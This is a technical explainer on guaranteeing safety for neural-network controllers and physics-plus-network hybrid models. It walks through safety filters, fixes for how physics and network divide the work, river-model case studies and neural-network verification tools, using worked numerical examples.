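The second test used a simulated four-legged robot on snowy and wet roads, at two target speeds on each. Phy-DRL kept the robot within its limits on height, heading and speed in all four settings, while a purely learned policy with ten times as much training broke them in all four. But Phy-DRL kept the robot's state inside the envelope only at the two lower speeds. The robot also remained safe at the higher speeds, but the theorem did not guarantee this, because its safety guarantee depends on the state staying in the envelope.

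### Networks that cannot destabilize the loop

Another approach changes what the network receives. Suppose for a moment that the unknown force comes entirely from outside, like a gust of wind, and call it w(k). A controller that knows the equation can work out the last gust from its measurements:

w(k−1) = x(k) − 1.2x(k−1) − u(k−1).

Now let u = −0.7x + q, where the network computes q from past gusts instead of from the state. The closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + q(k) + w(k). The controller does not affect the wind, so the network is not part of any feedback loop. If the network is stable, meaning that bounded inputs give bounded outputs, then x stays bounded whenever the gusts are bounded.

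This is an instance of the Youla parametrization, a result of linear control theory from the 1970s. It excludes destabilizing corrections without excluding useful ones. The network cannot produce the destabilizing correction 0.7x, because x would then be a growing response to past gusts, which no stable network can generate. For a linear plant with an exact model, every stabilizing linear controller can be written as the original controller plus some stable q. For example, with a steady gust of 0.1, q(k) = −w(k−1) removes the whole offset of 0.2, which is possible because the correction is not capped.

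The network still has to be stable for every setting of its weights. A simple case is a memory h that follows

h(k+1) = tanh(θ)·h(k) + b·w(k).

Training can set θ to any number, but tanh(θ) always lies between −1 and 1, so the memory always fades. Recurrent equilibrium networks extend this approach to large networks. They are called "recurrent" because they carry a memory from step to step, and "equilibrium" because some of their internal values are the solution of an equation that contains those same values. A formula converts freely chosen parameters into weights that always satisfy a stability condition, much as R = L·Lᵀ turned any matrix L into one that can only drain energy. Designers can also set a limit γ on how strongly the network amplifies its input.

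The same construction works for many nonlinear plants that are already stable, either naturally or because of an existing controller. Engineers keep any existing controller and train a stable network on the reconstructed disturbances to improve speed, energy use or some other measure. Poor training may fail to improve performance, but it can't make the system unstable as long as the model is right.

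But stability does not guarantee safety. The network q(k) = 10w(k−1) is stable, yet a steady gust of 0.1 moves the plant to x = 2.2, far outside ±0.5. If the network's amplification is at most γ and no gust exceeds δ, then |q| ≤ γδ and |x| ends at or below 2(1 + γ)δ. Capping the correction at γδ gives the same bound.

The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the plant's real coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the hand-designed controller still works, because the loop multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step. But the reconstructed "gust" now contains 0.1x, so the network's input depends on the state, which creates a feedback loop through the network. If q is five times the last reconstructed gust, the error grows by about 7% per step. If γ is below 4, no network can destabilize this plant. In general, the proof requires a small-gain condition like the one for Neural-ESO, so a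 stronger network leaves less room for model error.

*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) uses a network to adjust the parameters of a conventional controller within a permitted set, rather than the command itself. In the one-line plant, a network could choose any multiplier of −x between 0.3 and 1.1, and the loop would multiply the error by at most 0.9 at every step, apart from the effect of d. In plants with several states, switching quickly between settings that are each stable can still make the loop unstable. A single Lyapunov function that decreases for all permitted settings rules this out.

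### Backup controllers and safety filters

The remaining designs place no conditions on the network. Lui Sha, later a co-author of Phy-DRL, developed one of them, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complex controller runs the plant while a monitor tracks the state. The monitor switches to a simple backup controller before the state leaves the region from which the backup can recover.

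In the one-line plant, u = −0.7x can serve as the backup. With δ = 0.1, it keeps every state that starts within ±0.5 inside that range. Before each step, the monitor checks that the learned command will also keep the state in that range, using the condition |1.2x + u| + 0.1 ≤ 0.5. At x = 0.4, a learned command of −0.3 passes, but a command of zero fails because the next state could be 0.58, so the monitor substitutes the backup's −0.28. The proof holds for a network of any size, even one that is badly trained or malicious.

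A safety filter makes the smallest correction needed to keep a proposed command safe. Drgoňa and colleagues describe the predictive version, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the command closest to the proposed one for which the model predicts no violation. At x = 0.4, the safe commands run from −0.88 to −0.08, so the filter changes a proposed command of zero to −0.08 and leaves −0.3 unchanged. The filter is more permissive than the cap because it lets the network add anything from −0.6 to +0.2 to the hand-designed command of −0.28 in this state, while the cap had to be ±0.15 everywhere to cover the worst state.

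Looking one step ahead is not always enough. If the motor can deliver at most 0.15 in either direction, full braking from x = 0.4 against a steady force of 0.1 gives 0.43, then 0.466, then 0.509. The plant is still within its limits at 0.4, but no command can keep it within them against that force. With this motor the filter has to keep the state within ±0.25, where braking can still hold the plant. Predictive filters therefore plan several steps ahead and usually require the plan to end in a region known to be safe. Drgoňa and colleagues also describe control barrier functions, which avoid planning. The designer picks a function that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter limits how fast the function's value may fall, more strictly near the edge. The main difficulty is finding a function for which the motors can always meet this limit.

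A filter can also determine most of the control commands, leaving the learned policy little room to improve anything. *Temporal Attention* reports that in a predecessor, which combined a residual policy with a Lyapunov-based filter, the filter was active about 70% of the time on robot arms with many joints. Cao and colleagues make a related point in their earlier Phy-DRL paper, that architectures that assume nothing about the learner don't help it learn safer behaviour.

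Filters complicate training in another way. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), a robot project plan with no results yet, proposes adding a bounded correction to a learned policy's output and passing the sum through a fixed layer of constraints. It warns that the training data must record the correction the network chose, not the clipped command, as the network's action.

All these guarantees depend on the model inside the monitor or filter. Cao and colleagues note that the region a backup controller can protect often comes from a linearized model, and that the model's errors limit this region. In the example, the filter assumes that the unknown force never exceeds 0.1. If the force is 0.3, the filter still allows −0.08 at x = 0.4, and the plant ends up at 0.7. Retraining the network would not correct this, because the mistake is in the assumed bound, δ.

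## How can a learned part undermine the physics it is joined to?

The one-line plant had a known coefficient, 1.2. Engineers often know only the form of an equation and have to estimate its coefficients from the same data that trains the network. Suppose the plant really follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with nothing left out, and the hybrid model is

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + n(x(k)),

where training sets both the coefficient a and the network n. The right answer is a = 1.2 with n = 0. But a = 0.5 with n = 0.7x gives exactly the same predictions, and so does a = 3 with n = −1.8x. Ordinary training only reduces the prediction error, so it can end at any of these splits.

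This matters for verification because a proof about the equation alone says nothing about the sum. With a = 0.5, an engineer can prove in one line that the equation settles without any controller. The full model, like the plant, grows by 20% at every step. (A residual policy that cancels its controller causes the same trouble with commands instead of predictions.)

A bad split also makes the model extrapolate poorly. Suppose the training data cover x within ±0.5, and the network's output stays at 0.35 for every x above 0.5. At x = 2, the model with a = 0.5 predicts 0.5 × 2 + 0.35 = 1.35, while the plant moves to 2.4. The model with a = 1.2 and n = 0 correctly predicts 2.4, because its equation holds for every x.

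One-sided data can cause the same problem, as *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (Kon, Bruijnen and colleagues, 2022) shows. Suppose a machine needs the command 2r to reach position r, and the data contain only positive r. The formula 5r plus a network that outputs −3·max(r, 0) fits these data perfectly, but at r = −1 it gives −5 instead of −2. Without the network, the same data would have determined the coefficient. A follow-up, *Unifying Model-Based and Neural Network Feedforward* (Kon, Bruijnen and colleagues, 2022), shows that when only the network's last layer is trained, the physical coefficients are ambiguous if the network can reproduce part of the equation's output on the training data. Large networks usually can, since engineers choose them for their ability to fit almost anything.

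### Keeping the network as small as possible

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, proposed a remedy called APHYNITY. Among all the splits that fit the data, it looks for the one with the smallest network contribution:

minimise ‖n‖, subject to the equation plus the network fitting the data.

Here ‖n‖ is the overall size of the network's output on the training data. In the example above, the corrections in the three splits have sizes 0, 0.7x and 1.8x, so the rule gives a = 1.2.

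Whether the split is unique depends on which coefficients the equation can have. Each choice of coefficients gives one function, and the network must supply the difference between that function and the true one. The split is unique if exactly one of the available functions is nearest to the true one. Mathematicians call a set of functions a Chebyshev set if this holds for every possible true function. It holds if a can be any number, or any number within an interval. If a could only be 1.0 or 1.4, both choices would need a correction of size 0.2x, and the rule would not determine which to use. The equations in all of Yin and colleagues' experiments meet the Chebyshev condition.

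In practice, training cannot enforce a perfect fit. APHYNITY instead minimises the network's size plus a multiple of the prediction error, and keeps raising that multiple while errors remain. Yin and colleagues tested it on three simulated systems whose equations lacked a term. The errors in the estimated physical coefficients were:

| System | Missing from the equations | Equations alone | With APHYNITY |
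|---|---|---|---|
| Two reacting, spreading substances | The reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Wave | Damping | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Pendulum | Friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

On the first system, a network trained without any limit on the size of its contribution reduced the error to 6.4%. Most of the improvement came from adding a network, and the size rule removed about two-thirds of the remaining error. The size of the network's contribution also indicates how incomplete the equations are. Adding friction to the pendulum equation reduced the squared size from 132 to 8.5.

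Even a unique split can still be wrong, though. Suppose the plant follows 1.2x − 0.5x³ and the physics equation contains only a·x. If the data are spread evenly over ±1, the learned correction is smallest when a = 0.9, because 0.3x is the straight line closest to 0.5x³ on that range. If the data cover ±2, the closest line is 1.2x, so a = 0. The physical coefficient is 1.2 in both cases, but the estimate depends on the range of the data. The pendulum largely avoids this problem because friction depends on speed and gravity on angle, and speed and angle are nearly uncorrelated over many swings.

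### When training also chooses the equations

When engineers do not know even the form of the equation, an algorithm can select terms from a library, such as x, x² and sin x, with a penalty on the coefficients so that few terms remain. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) shows that limiting the network's size no longer guarantees a clean split between the physics and the network in this case.

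In their counterexample, the truth is φ₁ + φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are two library terms that are uncorrelated on the data and have an average square of 1. The model is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + g, where g is the network, and training minimises

(average squared error) + λ₂·‖g‖² + μ·(|w₁| + |w₂|).

The library can fit the truth exactly with both coefficients at 1 and no network. With λ₂ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, however, the formulas in the paper give

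w₁ = w₂ = 1 − μ(1 + λ₂)/(2λ₂) = 0.45

and g = μ/(2λ₂)·(φ₁ + φ₂) = 0.5φ₁ + 0.5φ₂. The network supplies half of a function that the library could fit by itself, because this is cheaper. For each term, the exact physical answer costs 0.1 in penalties. The split answer costs 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0725.

Increasing λ₂ to 10 would raise the coefficients to 0.945 and lower the network's share to 0.005. But the network is meant to supply real effects missing from the library, and it could then supply only one-eleventh of any such effect.

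OrthoReg penalises the overlap instead of the size. For each library term, it multiplies the network's output by that term at every data point, averages the products and squares the result. The penalty is the sum of these squares times a weight λ, and is zero when the network's output is uncorrelated with every term. In the example, λ = 10 again gives 0.945 and 0.005, but the network can now fit anything uncorrelated with the library terms without being penalised. The coefficients still fall short of 1 because of the penalty μ.

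Richter and Kilbertus tested OrthoReg on a simulated pendulum with three forces that were not in the library. OrthoReg kept 3.6 terms on average, compared with 6.8 for a hybrid that limited only the network's size. OrthoReg scored 0.93 and the other hybrid 0.61 on a measure where 1 means that the selected terms are exactly the true ones. In one test outside the training conditions, OrthoReg reduced the error in the predicted rates of change more than a hundredfold.

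Under the training conditions, however, OrthoReg's error in the predicted motion was about 12 times that of the size-limited hybrid. In another test outside those conditions, every method had an error of about 1, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. A second system had two separate regions of motion, and the models were trained on only one. In the other region, OrthoReg's error was 4.9 on the same scale and the size-limited hybrid's was 7.5, so neither was useful there. Richter and Kilbertus describe the method as a way to keep the physical part meaningful, which need not improve accuracy. They also find that it helps less when the data are very noisy or when the missing effects resemble library terms.

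The penalty restricts the network only at the sampled points. Suppose the library contains x and the data lie at −1, 0 and 1. The network n(x) = x − x³ is zero at all three points, so it incurs no penalty, but it outputs 0.375 at x = 0.5 and −6 at x = 2. More data would reveal the problem with this network, but a general guarantee would have to cover every network that training could produce. Richter and Kilbertus leave such a guarantee to future work.

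### Separating the two parts in precision machines

Kon and colleagues had already penalised overlap between the network and the physics in motion control. A feedforward controller calculates the motor command in advance from the path the machine should follow. Their controller adds a network to a physical formula with three coefficients, for stiffness, damping and mass. During training, a projection picks out the part of the network's output that the formula could have produced, and a penalty shrinks only that part.

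Kon and colleagues tested this on a simulated machine with no spring and with extra friction at low speeds. The estimated coefficients were:

| | Stiffness | Damping | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Formula alone | 0 | 1.18 | 5.00 |
| Formula and network, ordinary training | 6.30 | 25.91 | 6.90 |
| Formula and network, with the penalty | 0 | 1.17 | 5.00 |

Ordinary training gave the physics part of the model a spring that did not exist and 26 times the real damping, and the network learned to cancel both errors. The controller worked well on paths like those in the training data but failed on faster ones. When training included the penalty, the controller worked well on both.

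With the penalty, the coefficients stayed close to the values obtained by fitting the formula alone. Damping was still 17% too high because some of the extra friction resembles damping, just as 0.5x³ partly resembled a straight line. The model also succeeded on faster paths because the extra friction disappears at high speed and the network's output happened to stay near zero there, and the penalty guarantees neither. Kon and colleagues list controlling the network outside the training data as future work.

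*Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (Kon, de Vos and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method also works on real equipment. It was used to rotate the X-ray source and detector of a machine that surgeons use during operations, whose motion is hard to model because of cables and friction. The hybrid matched the required motor voltage about equally well with and without the penalty, with typical errors of 0.038 and 0.046 V respectively. The network contributed 0.325 V with the penalty and 1.410 V without it. The physical formula alone had missed the required voltage by 0.321 V, so the penalised network supplied about as much as was missing. Most of the unpenalised network's output must have gone into cancelling the formula.

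A useful check on any residual hybrid is to compare the size of the network's contribution with the error the equations leave on their own. If the contribution is far larger than that error, the model is split badly between physics and network. The check doesn't require knowing the network's weights.

The new controller cut the machine's average tracking error from 0.095° to 0.020°. However, the largest error, which a safety proof would depend on, barely changed, falling from 0.279° to 0.269°.

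### A river model that makes no sense

In a serial hybrid, the network can take over from the equations even though it adds nothing to them, as a study of British rivers shows. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, predicted daily river flow from rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation. Their physical model represents a catchment, the area that drains into a river, as a set of connected stores for snow, soil water and faster and slower flows. Eight parameters control how water moves between the stores. In the hybrid, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information from one day to the next, sets new values for these parameters every day.

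The researchers trained on records from 669 catchments for 1980 to 1997 and tested on those for 1998 to 2008. They scored each model by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast no better than always predicting the average flow. The pure network had a median score of 0.87, the hybrid 0.84 and the physical model with fixed parameters 0.76.

They then damaged the physics on purpose. In one version a single store, or bucket, replaced the whole structure. In another, which they called "NonSense", water passed through the slow underground store first and reached the soil last. The median scores were:

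| Physical structure | Fixed parameters | Network sets the parameters daily |
|---|---|---|
| Full river model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsensical order of stores | 0.51 | 0.80 |

With a network attached, the bucket model did slightly better than the full river model. The nonsensical hybrid beat the fixed-parameter river model in 60% of catchments. The pattern was similar in 60 catchments with little human influence, so dams and water withdrawals do not explain it.

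The single bucket shows how the network can bypass the physical structure. Outflow is Q = S/k, where S is the stored water and k is a parameter the network can set between 1 and 500 days. If the bucket holds 100 mm, the network can produce any daily outflow from 0.2 to 100 mm by varying k, so the equation rules out very little. In the nonsensical model, training pushed the delays in the first two stores down to their lower limits. In a reply to a referee, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues wrote that the network can "turn-off" parts of the physical model that do not help. They also expected that a model with no stores, only rainfall multiplied by a coefficient from the network, would very likely match the pure network.

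A good score for such a hybrid is therefore weak evidence that its physics is right. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using flow predictions alone to choose between physical structures.

### Was the sound structure worth anything?

The hybrid with the full river model also calculates soil moisture, which it was not trained on. Its estimates had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, a data set that reconstructs past land conditions with a model. The single bucket reached 0.82 and the nonsensical model 0.85, largely because soil moisture follows rainfall and evaporation, which every version receives as inputs. The hybrid's score is therefore only weak evidence that a sound structure can keep its physical meaning when a network sets its parameters. The river model with fixed parameters also scored 0.86, so the network had not improved the estimates.

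Better evidence is that the hybrid's soil moisture correlated closely with that of the fixed-parameter river model, with a median correlation of 0.96. The soil store evidently still worked as its designers intended. In one catchment, the parameters also varied plausibly with the seasons, so that the model held back more water in dry periods. In another, where the network had raised the score from 0.73 to 0.90, the parameters fluctuated rapidly. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to the network compensating for processes missing from the river model.

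Enforcing the mass balance sometimes made predictions worse. The hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, and the pure network in only 3. Of those 44, 37 were also among the worst for the physical model alone, which suggests that conservation of mass still held but was applied to faulty input data. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls on a catchment, the gauges record 60 mm and the river carries away 70 mm. A model that conserves mass can't release 70 mm if it has received only 60, whatever its parameters. A pure network can learn that this river carries more water than the recorded rainfall could supply. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* also finds that enforcing the balance appears to reduce the overall skill of river models.

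### Newer tests of whether the constraints help

A model's accuracy cannot show whether its neural network has taken over the role of the physical equations. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) therefore used entropy to measure how widely the network varies the physical parameters over time. If the equations are right, constant parameters should be enough.

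They first generated artificial river flows from a one-store model with known parameters of 0.8, 1.2 and 24. When the hybrid contained the same equations, the network found these values and kept them almost constant. When the hybrid contained wrong equations, it still fitted the flows, but the network kept changing the parameters to compensate for the errors in the equations. A third model had the right equations plus an unnecessary threshold, which became zero during training. A network therefore does not always undermine correct physics, even when nothing forces it to follow the equations.

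Parameter entropy depends on the number of parameters, so it cannot rank every pair of models correctly. For example, the model with the unnecessary threshold scored better than the true one. For such comparisons, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues instead measure the entropy of the network's internal memory.

Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues found that on real British catchments, performance came mainly from the neural network. The physical constraints often added little and sometimes made prediction harder. In some cases the network held parameters at values where they had no effect, or varied them to cancel the effect of a water store. Their 2026 paper, *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, presents the entropy test as a way to diagnose hybrid models that bypass their physical constraints.

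Other recent results are more favourable to physics. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* reports that hybrids performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases but had slightly lower errors in the most extreme events. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports a process-based model that matches the accuracy of deep learning on three continents. The gap between 0.76 and 0.87 in the British study may therefore reflect the particular river model used more than a general limit of physical models.

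Flow data may not be enough to identify the right structure. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) modeled 513 catchments using two types of mass-conserving model, traditional river models and more flexible networks. The two approaches selected the same structure in only 173 catchments, although they agreed on the number of state variables (one or two) in 386. Their overall accuracy differed little.

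A physical structure does give people more to check. If a hybrid river model calculates stored water and evaporation, for example, people can measure its errors in both. *HydroTuring* (2026) presents 37 tests of whether river models conserve mass, energy and momentum, and applies them to a published flood-forecasting LSTM run on artificial inputs. The LSTM could not be scored on 26 of the tests, mostly because it outputs only river flow, while the tests also need evaporation, stored water or heat. It passed 5 of the remaining 11 and failed 6.

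### Which guarantees survive a bad split?

Training can't remove guarantees that are built into the structure of the complete model, because they hold for any weights. The nonsensical river model still conserved water. The bioreactor's conserved total and the building model's protection against gain inversion hold for the same reason. Such guarantees are often modest, as the single bucket shows.

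An error bound for the complete model also remains valid. All the splits of the one-line plant make the same predictions on the data, so a bound on the difference between those predictions and the plant's behavior applies to every split. The bound holds only over the conditions for which it was established.

If a model divides the dynamics badly between the physics and the neural network, its physical coefficients lose their meaning. An engineer can't read a mass or a friction coefficient from the model, or check it against a data sheet. Extrapolation is no longer justified either, because the physical equations alone don't describe the plant. Any proof that examines only the physics fails for the same reason.

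A bad split can also make a true property impossible to prove. With u = −0.7x, the one-line plant's error halves at every step. If the model has a = 1.2 and n = 0, the proof is immediate. If it has a = 3 and n = −1.8x, the equation and controller without the network multiply the error by 2.3. A proof that uses only n(0) = 0 and the network's Lipschitz constant of 1.8 then has to allow for a factor as large as 2.3 + 1.8 = 4.1, so it fails even though the loop still halves the error at every step. The drone controllers' stability conditions likewise become harder to meet as the network's Lipschitz constant rises. Keeping the network's contribution small therefore helps verification even where it does not recover the true coefficients.

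## How much of the control loop can verification software check?

The stability proofs for drones represent a network by one number, its Lipschitz constant, and people work out the rest of the proof by hand. Verification software uses the network's individual weights. An engineer supplies the plant equations, the weights of every network in the loop, and a property to check over a stated range of states. The software returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

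α,β-CROWN, a leading tool of this kind, labels these results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown", as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. An unknown result tells the engineer nothing about safety. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that it occurs for unsafe systems and also for safe ones when the software's estimates are too loose.

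### Why the plant and controller must stay connected

Without the unknown force d, the one-line plant's next state is 1.2x + u, where the command u is −0.7x. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 1.2x lies within ±1.2 and u lies within ±0.7. Software that treats these ranges as unrelated adds them and puts the next state between −1.9 and 1.9. But 1.2x is highest exactly when u is lowest. Software that keeps both terms as multiples of the same x gets 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Over ten steps, the first method's range grows to about ±613, while the second's shrinks to about ±0.001.

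This is called the dependency problem, and it can arise from the way an engineer writes a formula. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, give an example, which in simpler notation is

2p²j + 2pq + p² = 2p·(q + p·(j + 0.5)).

The proof needs this quantity to be zero or less. Let p lie between 0.5 and 1, q between −2 and −1.5, and j between −1 and 1. Bounding the left side term by term gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which includes positive values and so doesn't prove the claim. The right side is equal to the left, but p appears in fewer places, so bounding it gives a tighter range of −5 to 0, which completes the proof.

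### Bounding a network with straight lines

Suppose a small network computes the same command as

u = −0.7·max(x, 0) + 0.7·max(−x, 0).

The function max(z, 0), known as ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. It has a kink at zero, so no straight line matches it, but for z between −1 and 1 it lies between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. Bounding each ReLU with these two lines shows that u is within 0.35 of −0.7x. The next state is then within 0.35 of 0.5x, so it lies between −0.85 and 0.85.

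This method is called linear bound propagation. Because the lines still depend on x, the resulting bounds are much tighter than ±1.9, though looser than the true ±0.5. α,β-CROWN applies the method to large networks by working backwards from the output to the input, one operation at a time, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. It handles the plant equations the same way, with lines above and below each sine, product or division.

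This calculation proves that the next state stays within ±0.9. It is inconclusive for ±0.6, so the software splits the range of x at zero and checks each half. Between 0 and 1, max(x, 0) is x and max(−x, 0) is zero, so the next state is exactly 0.5x. The other half works the same way, and the two results together prove the ±0.6 bound. For ±0.4, a quick search finds the counterexample x = 1, where the next state is 0.5. α,β-CROWN runs its steps in a similar order. It searches for a counterexample, tries to bound the whole range, and then splits the range until it has an answer or runs out of time.

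The splitting step, called branch-and-bound, limits the method. Cutting the range of every state into ten pieces gives 10,000 boxes for a plant with four states and a trillion for one with twelve. α,β-CROWN therefore splits only the boxes it has not yet settled, usually along the state that affects the bound most. It can check tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

### From one step to many

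To compute a reachable set, the software bounds the next state, uses the result as the new starting set and repeats. If the software stores each result as a plain box, it loses some accuracy at each step. For example, suppose the plant turns a square of states by 45° per step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

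The remedy is again to preserve the relations between variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, which stores each set as a linear function of the starting state plus a small interval for the error. DiffReach uses this form for both the plant and the network, whereas earlier tools often used a different method for each and passed only plain intervals between them.

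Plants that move continuously need a further approximation, because the software has to enclose the whole motion between two control commands. Nearly all current tools replace the equations with Taylor polynomials and a bound on the error. Xie and Alanwar show that this can fail badly on a wide set of states, using the example 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series, 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, converges only when x is between −0.2 and 0.2. At x = 1, the terms up to degree 10 add up to about −9.4 million, while the true value is 0.04. The resulting enclosure is 30 million times too wide. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval instead of its centre, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Similar fractions occur in the equations for vehicles and orbits, so known physics is not always easy to bound.

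### Checking a Lyapunov function

A reachable set covers a limited number of steps unless the software finds a set that the system never leaves, whereas a Lyapunov function covers all future time. The engineer or a training algorithm proposes a function V, which may itself be a neural network, and the software checks that V falls by at least a chosen fraction at every step.

For the one-line plant, let V = x² and require V to fall by at least 10%. The software then has to prove

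(0.5x)² − 0.9x² ≤ 0.

Suppose the software uses plain interval arithmetic, which bounds each term separately. For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at most 0.25 and the second is at least 0.225, so the difference could be as high as 0.025 and the check is inconclusive. If the interval is split at 0.75, the check succeeds on both halves. But for x between 0 and some small h, the first term can reach 0.25h² and the second can be zero. The check therefore fails near the target however small the interval is, even though the inequality is true.

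Engineers deal with this by allowing a small tolerance or leaving out a small region around the target. One example in the tutorial uses the same 10% and a tolerance of 0.000001. With V = x², this proves that x eventually settles within about ±0.003 of the target, which is good enough for most machines, although it doesn't prove that x converges to the target.

The software also has to show that the state stays where the check applies. α,β-CROWN can only check box-shaped regions, but a plant with several state variables can leave a box even while V is falling. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and check that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. A system that starts inside the box with V below ρ then stays in that region and converges to the target.

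### What the known equations contribute

All these tools need a formula for the plant. The mechanistic part of a hybrid model supplies one, but a fully learned model can too, because both α,β-CROWN and DiffReach accept a neural network as the plant model. The known equations matter more for how tight the bounds are than for supplying a formula.

The rows below illustrate this with the one-line plant. In each row, the ReLU controller from above controls the plant, and x starts between −1 and 1. The learned coefficients come from networks with the same two ReLU units as the controller.

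| Plant model | Range of the next state before any splitting |
|---|---|
| Equation 1.2x | ±0.85 |
| Equation 1.2x plus a residual network limited to ±0.1 | ±0.95 |
| Network that has learned 1.2x | ±1.45 |
| Equation 3x plus a network that has learned −1.8x | ±1.75 |

The equation 1.2x is a straight line, so bounding it adds no error. A network that has learned the same line adds 0.6 in each direction, because the software has to enclose its kinks. The last row, one of the bad splits of this plant described earlier, predicts the same motion as the first row but gives the loosest bound. One cut at zero would remove the excess here, because every kink is at zero. A real network has hundreds of kinks in different places, and each one may need its own cut.

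In the second row, the software uses only the limit on the residual network's output. Reading the weights could tighten the bound, but the engineer would have to repeat the check after every update.

Physics can also shrink the region to be searched. In the bioreactor with the pump off, X + 0.5·S stays at 6, so the biomass determines the sugar level. If the software cuts each range into 100 pieces, it has to check 100 boxes instead of 10,000. The engineer has to rewrite the model with one state to get this benefit, because software that bounds X and S separately would treat them as unrelated.

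### When the plant model contains a network

A residual network in the plant model adds work at every step. If the software analyses ten steps together to preserve the relations between them, it has to include ten copies of the residual network as well as ten of the controller.

The difference is larger in continuous time. DiffReach bounds the controller once per control interval, because the command stays constant during the interval, but it advances the plant equations in much smaller steps. If the controller acts every 20 milliseconds and each step lasts one millisecond, the software has to bound a network in the plant equations at least 20 times as often as it bounds the controller.

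Existing tools can represent models that combine physics with a neural network. The first example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial computes the next state as x + 0.1·n(x), where x is the current state and n is a network. The known part, x, contains no physics, however. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) adds the controller network's output to the known rates of change. A network that corrects errors in the physics could be added in the same way, but the experiments cover only controllers.

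A fair test of hybrid models would run one verifier on the same plant twice, once with a hybrid model and once with a fully learned one. Shen and Chou's software could do this, but they do not report such a comparison. Their closest result is for a quadrotor, where they compared the volume of each computed reachable set with that of a set found by dense sampling. Over the longest horizon, the computed set was typically 1.9 times as large for a learned model that followed a fixed list of commands in discrete time, and 18.6 times as large for a neural controller in continuous time with known quadrotor equations. The two cases also differ in how they treat time and in whether a controller responds to the state, so this result does not show that learned models are easier to verify.

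### How large a loop can the tools handle?

Recent results range from two states to 72, but the tasks are too different for a ranking:

| Work | Plant | States | Time covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cart | 4 | 20 steps (2 s) | 6–17 s per property |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Car | 4 | 50 steps (10 s) | 4–7 min per property |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 steps (1 s) | 1–3 h per property |
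| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | No fixed limit | 11 min, including training |
| Shen and Chou | Six linked quadrotors | 72 | 100 steps (2 s) | 0.2 s |

Akinwande and colleagues took their plants from the benchmarks of ARCH, a yearly competition for verification tools. Their method, FABRIC, encodes the network and plant as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is slow but precise. FABRIC calculates sets of states forwards from the starting states for most of the horizon, and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. If the forward and backward sets do not overlap, and the forward sets never touch the unsafe region, the loop is safe. A second backward calculation, from the goal, can prove that the system reaches it.

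For the car, FABRIC proved both properties two to four times faster than forward analysis alone. For the cart, the extra backward analysis made it slower. For the aircraft, it was faster at proving that the system avoids the unsafe region but slower at proving that it reaches the goal. Together, the two aircraft proofs took about twice as long as with forward analysis alone.

Network size had surprisingly little effect on the aircraft times. Forward analysis took 6,980 seconds with 32 units in each of three layers and 7,223 seconds with 128. For the cart, it took only 3.3 seconds with the largest controller, which had 200 units in each of three layers. The plants differ in several ways, but the aircraft's equations are much harder to enclose because they multiply rotation rates by squares of the orientation variables, and physics this difficult can make a loop hard to verify even when the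 network is small.

DiffReach is much faster because it makes a single pass with linear bounds instead of solving an optimisation problem. For the six quadrotors, its reachable set was on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the set found by sampling. The reachable set was looser for a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 states. Sampling put the tip of the arm within an area of 0.48 by 0.63 units, while DiffReach gave 0.84 by 1.23. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced DiffReach's area to 0.74 by 0.90 and still took less than half a second.

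Verification over long horizons remains difficult. In the quadrotor test with a neural controller, Shen and Chou extended the horizon up to five times its original length, and 42% of the runs produced reachable sets of infinite size. Splitting the starting ranges of the drone's three angles reduced this to 24%. The figure of 18.6 above excludes the infinite cases. Shen and Chou also list contact between objects as an open problem, which matters for robots that handle things.

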